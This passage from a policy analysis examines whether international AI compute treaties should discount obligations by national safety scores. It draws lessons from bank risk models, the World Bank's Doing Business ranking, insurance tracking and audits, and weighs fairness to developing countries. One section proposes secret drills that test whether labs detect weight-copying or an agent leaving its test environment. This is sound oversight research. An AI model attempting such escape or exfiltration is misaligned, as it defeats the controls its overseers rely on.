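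The new rule judges how well a country enforces its export controls, which is closer to scoring domestic oversight than accepting a vague promise in return for a known reward, as the old rule did. But case-by-case review makes the new reward hard to predict. Malaysia can't calculate how many more chips it would get for hiring another hundred customs inspectors. A safety discount would need to both check performance and offer a known reward.

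Under the new rule, the department will also monitor countries that tolerate evasion and consider restricting imports from them as a penalty, according to Asianet Newsable. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the Commerce Secretary can add countries to the licence list. Chips bound for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from the five-country requirement if the exporter files monthly reports, however weak the host country's controls are. An American official judging Brazil's export controls is also deciding who may buy American products, a conflict of interest that an international scorer would need to avoid.

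### Banks that measured their own risk

Since the 2000s, banking regulators have rewarded lower risk with lower capital requirements. Capital is the shareholders' money that a bank must use to fund part of its lending, and it absorbs losses when borrowers default. The required amount depends on the bank's risk-weighted assets, in which a €100 loan with a risk weight of 50% counts as €50. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, let large banks estimate these weights with their own models if supervisors approved. A careful lender would then need less capital.

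In *Analysis of risk-weighted assets for credit risk in the banking book* (2013), the committee asked 32 large banks to rate the same governments, banks and companies. It then calculated how far each bank's estimates would move its ratio of capital to risk-weighted assets from a benchmark of 10%. A few outliers came out as low as 8% or as high as 12%, but most banks were closer to 10%. A bank at 12% had reduced its measured risk by a sixth without changing its loans.

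Estimates of trading risk varied even more. In a separate exercise published that year, banks calculated how much capital they would need for the same diversified set of investments, and their answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Part of the gap arose because supervisors make some banks hold more capital than their models calculate.

The different answers don't prove that any bank cheated. The 32 banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier, and the committee attributed up to three-quarters of the variation in banks' average risk weights to real differences in what they owned. As with the published ratings of AI companies, the disagreement was mainly about amounts rather than rankings, and the amounts determined how much capital a bank needed.

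Better evidence of gaming comes from Germany, where banks moved their loans to the new system in stages. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2016), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that the banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Compared with loans still under the old system, loans under the new one had lower risk weights but higher default rates. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk.

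Researchers could detect the bias in the German banks' forecasts because they had thousands of defaults to compare them with. AI safety scores have no comparable record of catastrophes, so a similar bias might last much longer. Mehta, who borrows heavily from banking rules, considers gaming the most important structural weakness of the proposed AI metrics and accepts that they could give false assurance.

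### The World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking

Governments respond to scores too, even when no money directly depends on them. From 2003 the World Bank's *Doing Business* reports measured how easy it was to start a company, get a construction permit or enforce a contract, and the bank later ranked countries on the results. In the year to May 2019 the bank counted 294 reforms in 115 economies. India, whose government had set a target of reaching the top 50, climbed from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

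Some of those reforms were substantial, such as the insolvency law India adopted in 2016. But the ranking measured only Delhi and Mumbai, so a government that cared about its position had more reason to carry out reforms there than elsewhere. The ranking also relied largely on experts' accounts of what the law required. Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett (2015), in *How Business Is Done in the Developing World*, compared those accounts with surveys of firms and found that the official times were a poor guide to how long firms actually waited. Whatever the official time, well-connected firms could get a permit quickly and others could wait a long time.

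The World Bank ended the ranking in September 2021 because of irregularities in the data. An internal review had found that China should have been 85th in the 2018 edition instead of 78th, and that the data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan also contained errors. The law firm WilmerHale concluded that staff had changed China's data under pressure from the bank's leadership, while the bank was seeking China's support for a funding increase. Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, rejected the findings about her. A panel of outside academics told the bank to stop selling governments advice on how to improve their scores.

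A treaty body could face stronger pressure because a higher score under a cap would let State A run more chips, whereas the seven places China gained affected its reputation.

### A discount that made drivers safer

Car insurance provides the best evidence that a discount can improve safety itself. Jin and Vasserman (2021), in *Buying Data from Consumers*, studied a large American insurer that offered drivers a possible discount if they let a device track their driving for a few months. Careful drivers were more likely to accept, so part of the discount rewarded people who were already safe. But those who accepted also became about 30% safer while the device was in the car. The study measured safety by insurance claims, which drivers can't improve through better paperwork.

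The improvement in driving faded when the tracking stopped. Safety practice could slip in the same way under a treaty that graded a country once and then let it keep its discount. The device also recorded driving directly, while much of a national safety score would come from documents. AI developers have no equivalent of insurance claims, which arrive in large numbers and come from other people.

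The evidence for lighter inspection as a reward is weaker. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson 2012) compared companies that California's workplace safety agency chose at random for inspection with similar companies that it did not inspect. The inspected companies had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. If inspections prevent accidents, a treaty body that rewards a state with fewer inspections gives up some of that benefit.

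The United States already exempts workplaces with good safety programmes from routine inspections, under a scheme called the Voluntary Protection Programs. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2009 that some workplaces had stayed in the scheme after fatal accidents. It also found that the agency running the scheme had not properly evaluated whether it worked.

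### Protecting the score

The most useful safeguard is probably to stop those being examined from choosing their examiners. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in which a random half of the factories got randomly assigned auditors, paid a fixed fee from a central fund. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates, but when other technicians repeated some of the measurements, they found that 59% did. The new auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that should have failed. The factories also cut their pollution, so more accurate scores led to better conduct.

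AI has fewer independent auditors, and most safeguards are harder to measure than smoke. Independent checks can also easily leave out what is difficult to test. Under a January 2026 US rule on chip sales to China, an outside laboratory has to verify the chip's performance, while the buyer has to demonstrate "sufficient security procedures" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which are much harder to test.

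A treaty body could also publish each state's own safety factor next to one from a standard table, as Mehta suggests for companies' compute figures. Suppose State A assesses itself at 0.60 and the table gives 0.75. The gap amounts to 9 of A's 60 units. A might be exaggerating, or it might have good safeguards that the table doesn't cover. The treaty body could use the higher factor until A explained the difference. If the gap widened every year with no visible change in A's laboratories, the treaty body would have a reason to send auditors.

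Credit should expire, because a good test result for a model no longer in use is weak evidence about the current one. Evidence about models might need to expire after six months, since resistance to jailbreaking can change a lot in that time, while evidence about laws and staffing could last for a year or two. Mehta would base requirements on an average over weeks or a few quarters, so that a company gains little by behaving well only on assessment day. But a dangerous test result would tighten controls immediately.

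Penalties for hiding breaches need to reflect how rarely outsiders discover them. Suppose A pays $1 million for each adjusted unit, and a serious breach would lower its score from 0.8 to 0.5. Its adjusted figure would rise from 36 to 45 units, so reporting the breach would cost $9 million. If the only penalty for hiding it were the same $9 million, A would expect to save money by keeping quiet unless discovery were certain. If A instead lost its whole discount of 24 units for three years when caught, the penalty would be $72 million, and hiding the breach would save money on average only if the chance of discovery were below 12.5% (9 ÷ 72). If A also lost only 0.1 of its score for a breach it reported promptly, reporting would cost $3 million and the break-even chance would fall to about 4%.

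Under a cap, the same penalty may be too harsh to use. Without its discount, A's 60 units would be 20 over the limit of 40, and A would have to switch off a third of its compute. Officials might prefer to find that no concealment had occurred rather than impose that penalty. A smaller loss of credit, applied every time, would probably deter more.

### What a floor of 72.5% would do

Even with these precautions, scores will sometimes be too generous, so a treaty might limit how much a score can achieve. The Basel Committee did this in 2017 with its output floor. A bank calculates its total risk-weighted assets twice, once with the methods its supervisor has approved, including its own models, and once with standardised methods alone. The total it must use is:

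the larger of (approved methods) and (72.5% × standardised methods)

If the standardised total is €100 billion and the bank's models produce a total of €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. If the models produce €80 billion, the floor has no effect. The floor is a minimum, not a cap on the modelled figure as Mehta describes it. It applies to the bank's total, so the weight on a particular loan can fall below 72.5% of its standardised weight. The committee's timetable raises the floor in steps to 72.5% in 2028, and the European Union's timetable reaches that level in 2030.

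If a similar floor applied to State A, its safety factor could not fall below 0.725. Its assessed factor of 0.6 would rise to that level, and its figure would rise from 36 to 43.5. The analogy isn't exact, because standardised banking rules already give safer loans a lower weight, while a raw count gives no credit for safety. If a standard table gave A a factor of 0.8, its standard figure would be 48 and the floor would be 72.5% of that, or 34.8. A would then keep its 36, which is above the floor. Negotiators would have to specify which figure the floor is a percentage of.

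The floor considerably limits how far A could exceed the cap if its precautions turn out to be worthless. Its risk would be at most 38% over the cap, rather than the 67% that would be possible without a floor, as in the earlier example.

But the floor removes the incentive for states that reach it. With a maximum discount of 0.5, a score of 0.55 is enough to bring the factor down to the floor of 0.725. State A, at 0.8, would gain nothing by improving to 0.9, and it could dismiss inspectors and let its score fall to 0.55 without raising its factor.

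An alternative is to lower the maximum discount to 0.275. A perfect score would then produce a factor of 0.725, and every improvement in the score would still lower the factor.

| Rule | A's figure | A's gain from improving by 0.1 | B's gain from improving by 0.1 | A's real compute at a cap of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum discount 0.5, no floor | 36 | 3 units | 1.5 units | 66.7 units |
| Maximum discount 0.5, floor at 0.725 | 43.5 | None | 1.5 units | 55.2 units |
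| Maximum discount 0.275, no floor | 46.8 | 1.65 units | 0.8 units | 51.3 units |

The floor suits a treaty meant mainly to bring weak regulators up to a decent level, because B keeps its full incentive. The smaller discount is better if most of the danger lies in A, where further improvement matters most. At $1 million per unit, reforms that cost $1 million would still bring A a net gain under the smaller discount, but not B. A would resist both rules because either would put its existing 60 units over the cap of 40.

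### A trial to separate practice from paperwork

Governments could test whether a discount changes safety practice before putting it into a treaty. There are few countries to compare, so a trial could compare different safeguards within the same companies.

A trial could cover a dozen developers and 20 safeguards, such as blocking test agents' internet access, detecting attempts to copy model weights and reporting incidents on time. The organisers would randomly choose ten safeguards for each developer, and only those would count towards its reward. The developer would know which ten counted, but would still have to meet its legal duties on the others. Assessors who didn't know which safeguards counted would score all 20 from documents and interviews, at the start and again after a year.

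The organisers would also run secret drills on all 20. Working with one or two trusted people in each company, they might try to copy a dummy set of model weights, or have a harmless agent attempt to leave its test environment, and record whether anyone noticed. The drill results would not affect the reward, so nobody would have a financial reason to prepare for them. By comparing the two sets of results, the organisers could tell apart several responses that would look the same in a published score:

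| Document scores for rewarded safeguards | Drill results | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Improve | Improve for rewarded safeguards | The reward changed practice |
| Improve | No change | The reward changed the paperwork |
| Improve | Improve for rewarded safeguards, worsen for the others | Companies moved effort to whatever counted |
| No change | No change | The reward was too small, or never reached the people responsible |

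The trial would be just about large enough. Twelve developers, each with ten rewarded and ten unrewarded safeguards, would give 120 drills in each group. If companies passed 40% of drills on unrewarded safeguards and 60% on rewarded ones, organisers would need roughly 100 drills per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if results within a company were correlated. Some improvements would also carry over to unrewarded safeguards, since better monitoring can catch a thief as well as an escaping agent, so the trial would understate the reward's effect.

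The money would have to go directly to the companies, so the trial would not show whether a government passes on a reward it receives under a treaty. A drill also cannot test whether managers would delay a valuable product. The minutes of real release decisions could show that, but a year might produce only a few decisions in which safety and profit conflicted.

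## Whether a discount rewards the countries and companies already ahead

A discount could make AI developers safer and still be unfair. The countries with the most compute can usually afford good regulators and testing institutes, and they would probably write the scoring rules too. They would then get lighter duties for the world's largest AI programmes, while countries with few chips and few inspectors would get little reduction.

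### What developing countries have asked for

No government has proposed a safety discount, so none has had to object to one, but developing countries have raised each part of the objection against AI rules in general. Their main negotiating bloc at the United Nations is the Group of 77, which has more than 130 members and usually issues joint statements with China. The closest it has come to discussing scores is the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), delivered in New York on 13 May. It opposes imposing "standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement" and asks for a larger role for developing countries in setting them. A safety score would be a standard of this kind, and it would also affect how much a country pays.

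In July, the G77 and China told the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva, that governance would fail if only the most technologically capable countries shaped it. The bloc isn't asking for lax rules, since in a May statement it called voluntary approaches insufficient for dealing with systemic risks.

The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes a similar complaint about who sets standards. The conference is based in Beijing, and the report was led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University. China sides with countries like State C in these debates, even though it has enough compute to be State A or B.

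*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) discusses the "Brussels Effect", in which other countries adopt EU regulation, and critics' concern that some of them can't enforce it. By July 2025, about 13 African countries had AI strategies or draft policies, mostly non-binding. A score based on binding duties and enforcement would put most of these countries near zero, partly because they lack money, but also because a country with no frontier developer has little reason to set up a frontier regulator.

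The tests behind a score may also work less well outside the countries that designed them. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) reports that safety evaluations designed elsewhere don't transfer reliably to African settings, and that only one African country belongs to the international network of AI safety institutes. A country looking for another to imitate would have to choose between different approaches. *The AI Race* (2025), from the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries, contrasts the largely deregulatory American approach with the EU's risk-based one. Scorers would have to decide which deserved more credit.

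### Who pays when countries share a bill

The objection is easiest to see when countries share a fixed total, such as the $100 million inspection bill. Each state's share is:

share = (Q × safety factor) ÷ (the sum of Q × safety factor for all states)

| State | Safety factor | Share on raw compute | Share on adjusted metric | Cost per unit of real compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 60% | 49.7% | $0.83 million |
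| B | 0.90 | 30% | 37.2% | $1.24 million |
| C | 0.95 | 10% | 13.1% | $1.31 million |

C's share rises even though it has added no chips and dismissed no inspectors, because its safety factor is above the average of 0.725 for all 100 units. To get back to 10%, C would have to raise its safety score from 0.1 to 0.6. If A improved its score from 0.8 to 0.9 while C stayed at 0.1, C's share would rise again, to 13.7%.

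B, the second-largest power, pays for $7.2 million of A's $10.3 million saving, and C pays for the other $3.1 million. A country in B's position would therefore probably object at least as strongly as the poorer ones.

The discount matters more if the states are sharing out cuts in compute. Suppose they have to switch off 20 units between them. If they split the cuts in proportion to raw compute, each would lose a fifth of its chips. If they used the adjusted metric instead, A would lose 17%, B 25% and C 26%.

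None of this happens when the treaty sets each state's duty independently. At a fixed fee of $1 million per adjusted unit, C pays $9.5 million instead of $10 million, whatever A scores. But the treaty body collects only $72.5 million. If the inspectors still need $100 million, it has to raise the fee to about $1.38 million per unit, which brings back the same shares as in the table. C avoids the extra cost only if safer conduct in A reduces the inspectors' work or someone else makes up the difference.

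Real compute may be more concentrated than in the example. The UN's scientific panel on AI reported that two countries hold roughly 90% of the compute behind the world's leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). If both scored 0.8 for oversight and every other country scored 0.1, the discount would raise the other countries' combined share of a bill from 10% to 15%.

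### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Climate negotiators have argued about this kind of unfairness for decades. Under the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, all countries share a duty to deal with a global problem, but some owe more than others. The Rio Declaration of 1992 asks more of developed countries because they put more pressure on the environment and have more money and technology. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 therefore set binding emission targets only for developed countries. The Paris Agreement of 2015 calls for every country to set a target, but still asks developed countries to take the lead.

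In climate policy, contribution and capacity usually both add to rich countries' duties, because those countries have emitted more and can afford to do more. A safety discount can make the two conflict. A's large base quantity still gives it the largest figure, which reflects its contribution. But a high safety score takes money and expertise, so capacity reduces a country's duties here, whereas it adds to them under the climate principle. If C could afford A's regulators and matched its score of 0.8, C's figure would fall from 9.5 to 6 with the same chips.

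A's diplomats could reasonably reply that a country's contribution is the risk it produces, and that A's precautions reduce that risk. If the scores are right, A produces 36 units of risk and C produces 9.5, so C's share of the total is in fact 13.1%. On this view, C's share has grown because A became safer, and assessing A at 60 units would count danger it has already removed.

This answer depends on the scores being accurate. If A's precautions remove 20% of its risk instead of the assessed 40%, its fair share of the bill is 56.8% and C's is 11.2%, so A pays $7.1 million too little and C pays $1.9 million too much. Even if the scores are right, A is still nearly four times as large a source of risk as C, despite the care it takes with each chip.

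In July, two networks of civil society groups from developing countries asked for the climate principle to apply to international AI cooperation, in a joint statement published by CIPESA (2026), an African digital policy organisation. They mainly wanted global commitments to fund AI infrastructure in poorer countries, and didn't discuss how to divide duties for dangerous systems. Ullah and Sohail come closer to that in *Regulating AI Across Borders*, which proposes a binding treaty with tiers of obligations. Tiers could follow the climate principle by putting the heaviest duties on the states most able to carry them out.

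### Nuclear weapons and free carbon permits

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is the best-known agreement that favours countries already ahead. It recognises a country as a nuclear-weapon state only if it had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which limited the status to the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Every other member agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, the treaty promised them help with peaceful nuclear technology and committed all members to negotiate towards disarmament. The United States and the Soviet Union did much to shape the deal, since they had formed a tacit partnership to stop the weapons spreading, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*.

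Belfield, whose plan for withholding chips borrows from this treaty, concedes that critics could call it an unfair divide between states that may have a dangerous capability and states that may not. A safety discount is more open, because C could in principle earn A's score, while the treaty counts only countries that tested a bomb before 1967 as nuclear powers. The US chip caps of 2025, which exempted 18 allies, were closer to the nuclear model. But the treaty at least offered the other countries something in exchange. A discount on its own offers C nothing, and resembles letting a nuclear power count fewer of its warheads because it guards them well.

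Early carbon permits are a closer financial parallel. From 2005 to 2007, EU governments had to give away at least 95% of the permits in their new carbon market, and they mostly based each company's allocation on its past emissions, so the biggest polluters got the most. Many electricity companies then raised their prices as though they had paid for the permits, and kept the extra money. Since 2013, companies have had to buy permits for most power stations, while factories get free ones under a benchmark based on the cleanest tenth of plants in their industry.

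A safety discount is better justified than those first permits because it depends on precautions rather than past pollution. It still gives a larger benefit to bigger countries, which matters most if countries can sell what they don't use. A could then sell its 24 spare units to countries trying to catch up.

### Large and small companies

Companies can face the same problem within one country, because many safety costs don't shrink with the size of the developer. In Christoph's scheme, careless developers need 1.3 permits for each unit of compute and careful ones need 0.7. If a good safety programme costs $10 million a year and a permit costs $1 million, the programme saves $0.6 million per unit and pays for itself only in companies with more than about 17 units. A company with 100 units would spend $0.8 million per unit on permits and safety together. One with 5 units would spend less by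 skipping the programme and paying $1.3 million per unit.

Belfield replies that a compute threshold spares small developers altogether. He expects frontier regulation to concern only five to ten of the biggest companies, for which compliance would be a small part of the cost of development. That mostly answers the worry about start-ups far from the frontier, but a company crossing the threshold would suddenly face the full cost of compliance just as it began to compete with the leaders.

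A national score also disadvantages newcomers in a way that a threshold may not fix. In the earlier example of three developers with 50, 30 and 20 units, the smallest scored only 0.1, and the country's 100 units counted as 70. If the government moved the smallest company's chips to the largest, which scored 0.8, the 100 units would count as 63. A government could do this quietly, through subsidies or access to public data centres, and describe it as safety policy.

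Companies would also lobby over what the score measures. OpenAI does much worse on transparency than in the other published ratings, so it would presumably want transparency to count for little, while IBM would want the opposite. Each government would hear mainly from its own companies, and governments with a leading developer in their country would get the most expert advice.

The language model market is already concentrated. Third World Network, an organisation that follows development issues, cites a RAND analysis which found that American models received about 93% of visits to the major platforms in August 2025.

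### What fairer rules would cost in accuracy

An unfair treaty can be less safe as well as less popular. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for involving more countries in AI governance may be that any effective system has to be global. If C left the treaty because its bill had gone up, developers looking for weaker rules could move there. Belfield calls such a place a "compute haven", by analogy with a tax haven.

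Negotiators could protect C in several ways. The table shows how each would divide the $100 million bill and how far it would move the metric away from the scorers' own estimate of risk.

| Rule | A pays | B pays | C pays | Error added to the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discount | $49.7 million | $37.2 million | $13.1 million | None |
| Credit only for improvement, on the first day | $60 million | $30 million | $10 million | A overstated by 24 units, B by 3, C by 0.5 |
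| C scored relative to its capacity, at 0.5 | $51.1 million | $38.3 million | $10.6 million | C understated by 2 units |
| States below 15 units exempt | $57.1 million | $42.9 million | Nothing | C's 9.5 units left out |
| Paid help raises C's score to 0.6 | $51.4 million | $38.6 million | $10 million | None, if the improvement is real |
| C's share limited to its share of raw compute | $51.4 million | $38.6 million | $10 million | None |

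Credit for improvement removes A's head start, but it soon gives misleading figures. If A's score rises from 0.8 to 0.9 and C's from 0.1 to 0.4, A gets credit for 0.1 and C for 0.3. Each of C's chips would then count as less dangerous than each of A's, although the scorers believe the reverse. Governments would also have a reason to delay reforms until after the starting date, and those that acted earlier would get no credit.

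In January, the G77 and China asked that discussions of AI governance take full account of developing countries' capacities. Scoring a country against what it could reasonably afford fits that request. But a stolen model can do the same damage whether the regulator that failed to protect it was rich or poor. The allowance causes only a small error for C because C is small. If B claimed the same allowance and got 0.5 instead of 0.2, the metric would understate its risk by 4.5 units.

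An exemption does little harm as long as the exempt states stay small. But the World Internet Conference warns that a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a risk for all of them. A company could also put 14 units in each of several exempt states. It makes more sense to exempt states from paying than from reporting, because the treaty body would notice the chips arriving if states still had to report them.

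Developing countries ask for paid help more than any other remedy. In their July statement, the G77 and China asked for support that goes beyond isolated training courses and strengthens institutions, including regulators. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that the meeting's official summary also notes calls for investment in institutional capacity. At the earlier price of $1 million a year for each 0.1, C would need $5 million to raise its score to 0.6, but would save only $3.1 million on its bill. A could pay the $5 million and still be $3.6 million better off than under a raw count. The permit auctions in Christoph's scheme would be another source of money.

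The effect on C's bill depends on the type of help. Belfield describes French proposals from 2024 that included a "1% AI" scheme to fund computing infrastructure in developing countries. Five more units of chips without better oversight would add 4.75 units to C's adjusted figure and raise its bill, while money for inspectors would lower it. Donors might also pay consultants to write laws that score well but that nobody enforces, and the metric would then understate C's risk.

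Limiting C's share is the simplest option. The treaty body would still record C's risk as 9.5 units and would change only the bill. But C would pay $10 million at any score from 0 to 0.6, so it would have no financial reason to start improving. The same limit can't apply to everyone, because if neither B nor C could pay more than its raw share, A would pay $60 million again and lose its discount.

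A fairer bill would still leave the leading powers in charge of the scoring rules. The scientific panel that the UN set up to assess AI is one model for sharing that control. The UN says the panel's 40 experts come from every region of the world and serve independently of any government or company. A similar group could write the criteria and choose the scorers. It could also make scores more accurate, for example by testing whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Hausa or Bengali.

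Wider control could also add concerns to the score that have little to do with danger abroad. Okolo and Raji note that the African Union's AI strategy covers environmental harm and the erosion of native knowledge and cultural identity. Those are reasonable concerns for African governments, but they belong in a different measure. If they made up a quarter of the score and A scored 0.4 on them, its overall score would fall from 0.8 to 0.7 and its figure would rise from 36 to 39, even though the risk to other countries had not changed.

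Small countries would need practical help to use their seats. In April, the G77 and China asked the organisers of the Geneva meeting for travel support and no overlapping sessions, because many of their delegations are small. Getting the United States to take part may be harder. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that the United States joined the Geneva dialogue only at working level. The country would also have little reason to accept a score from a body it had not helped design.
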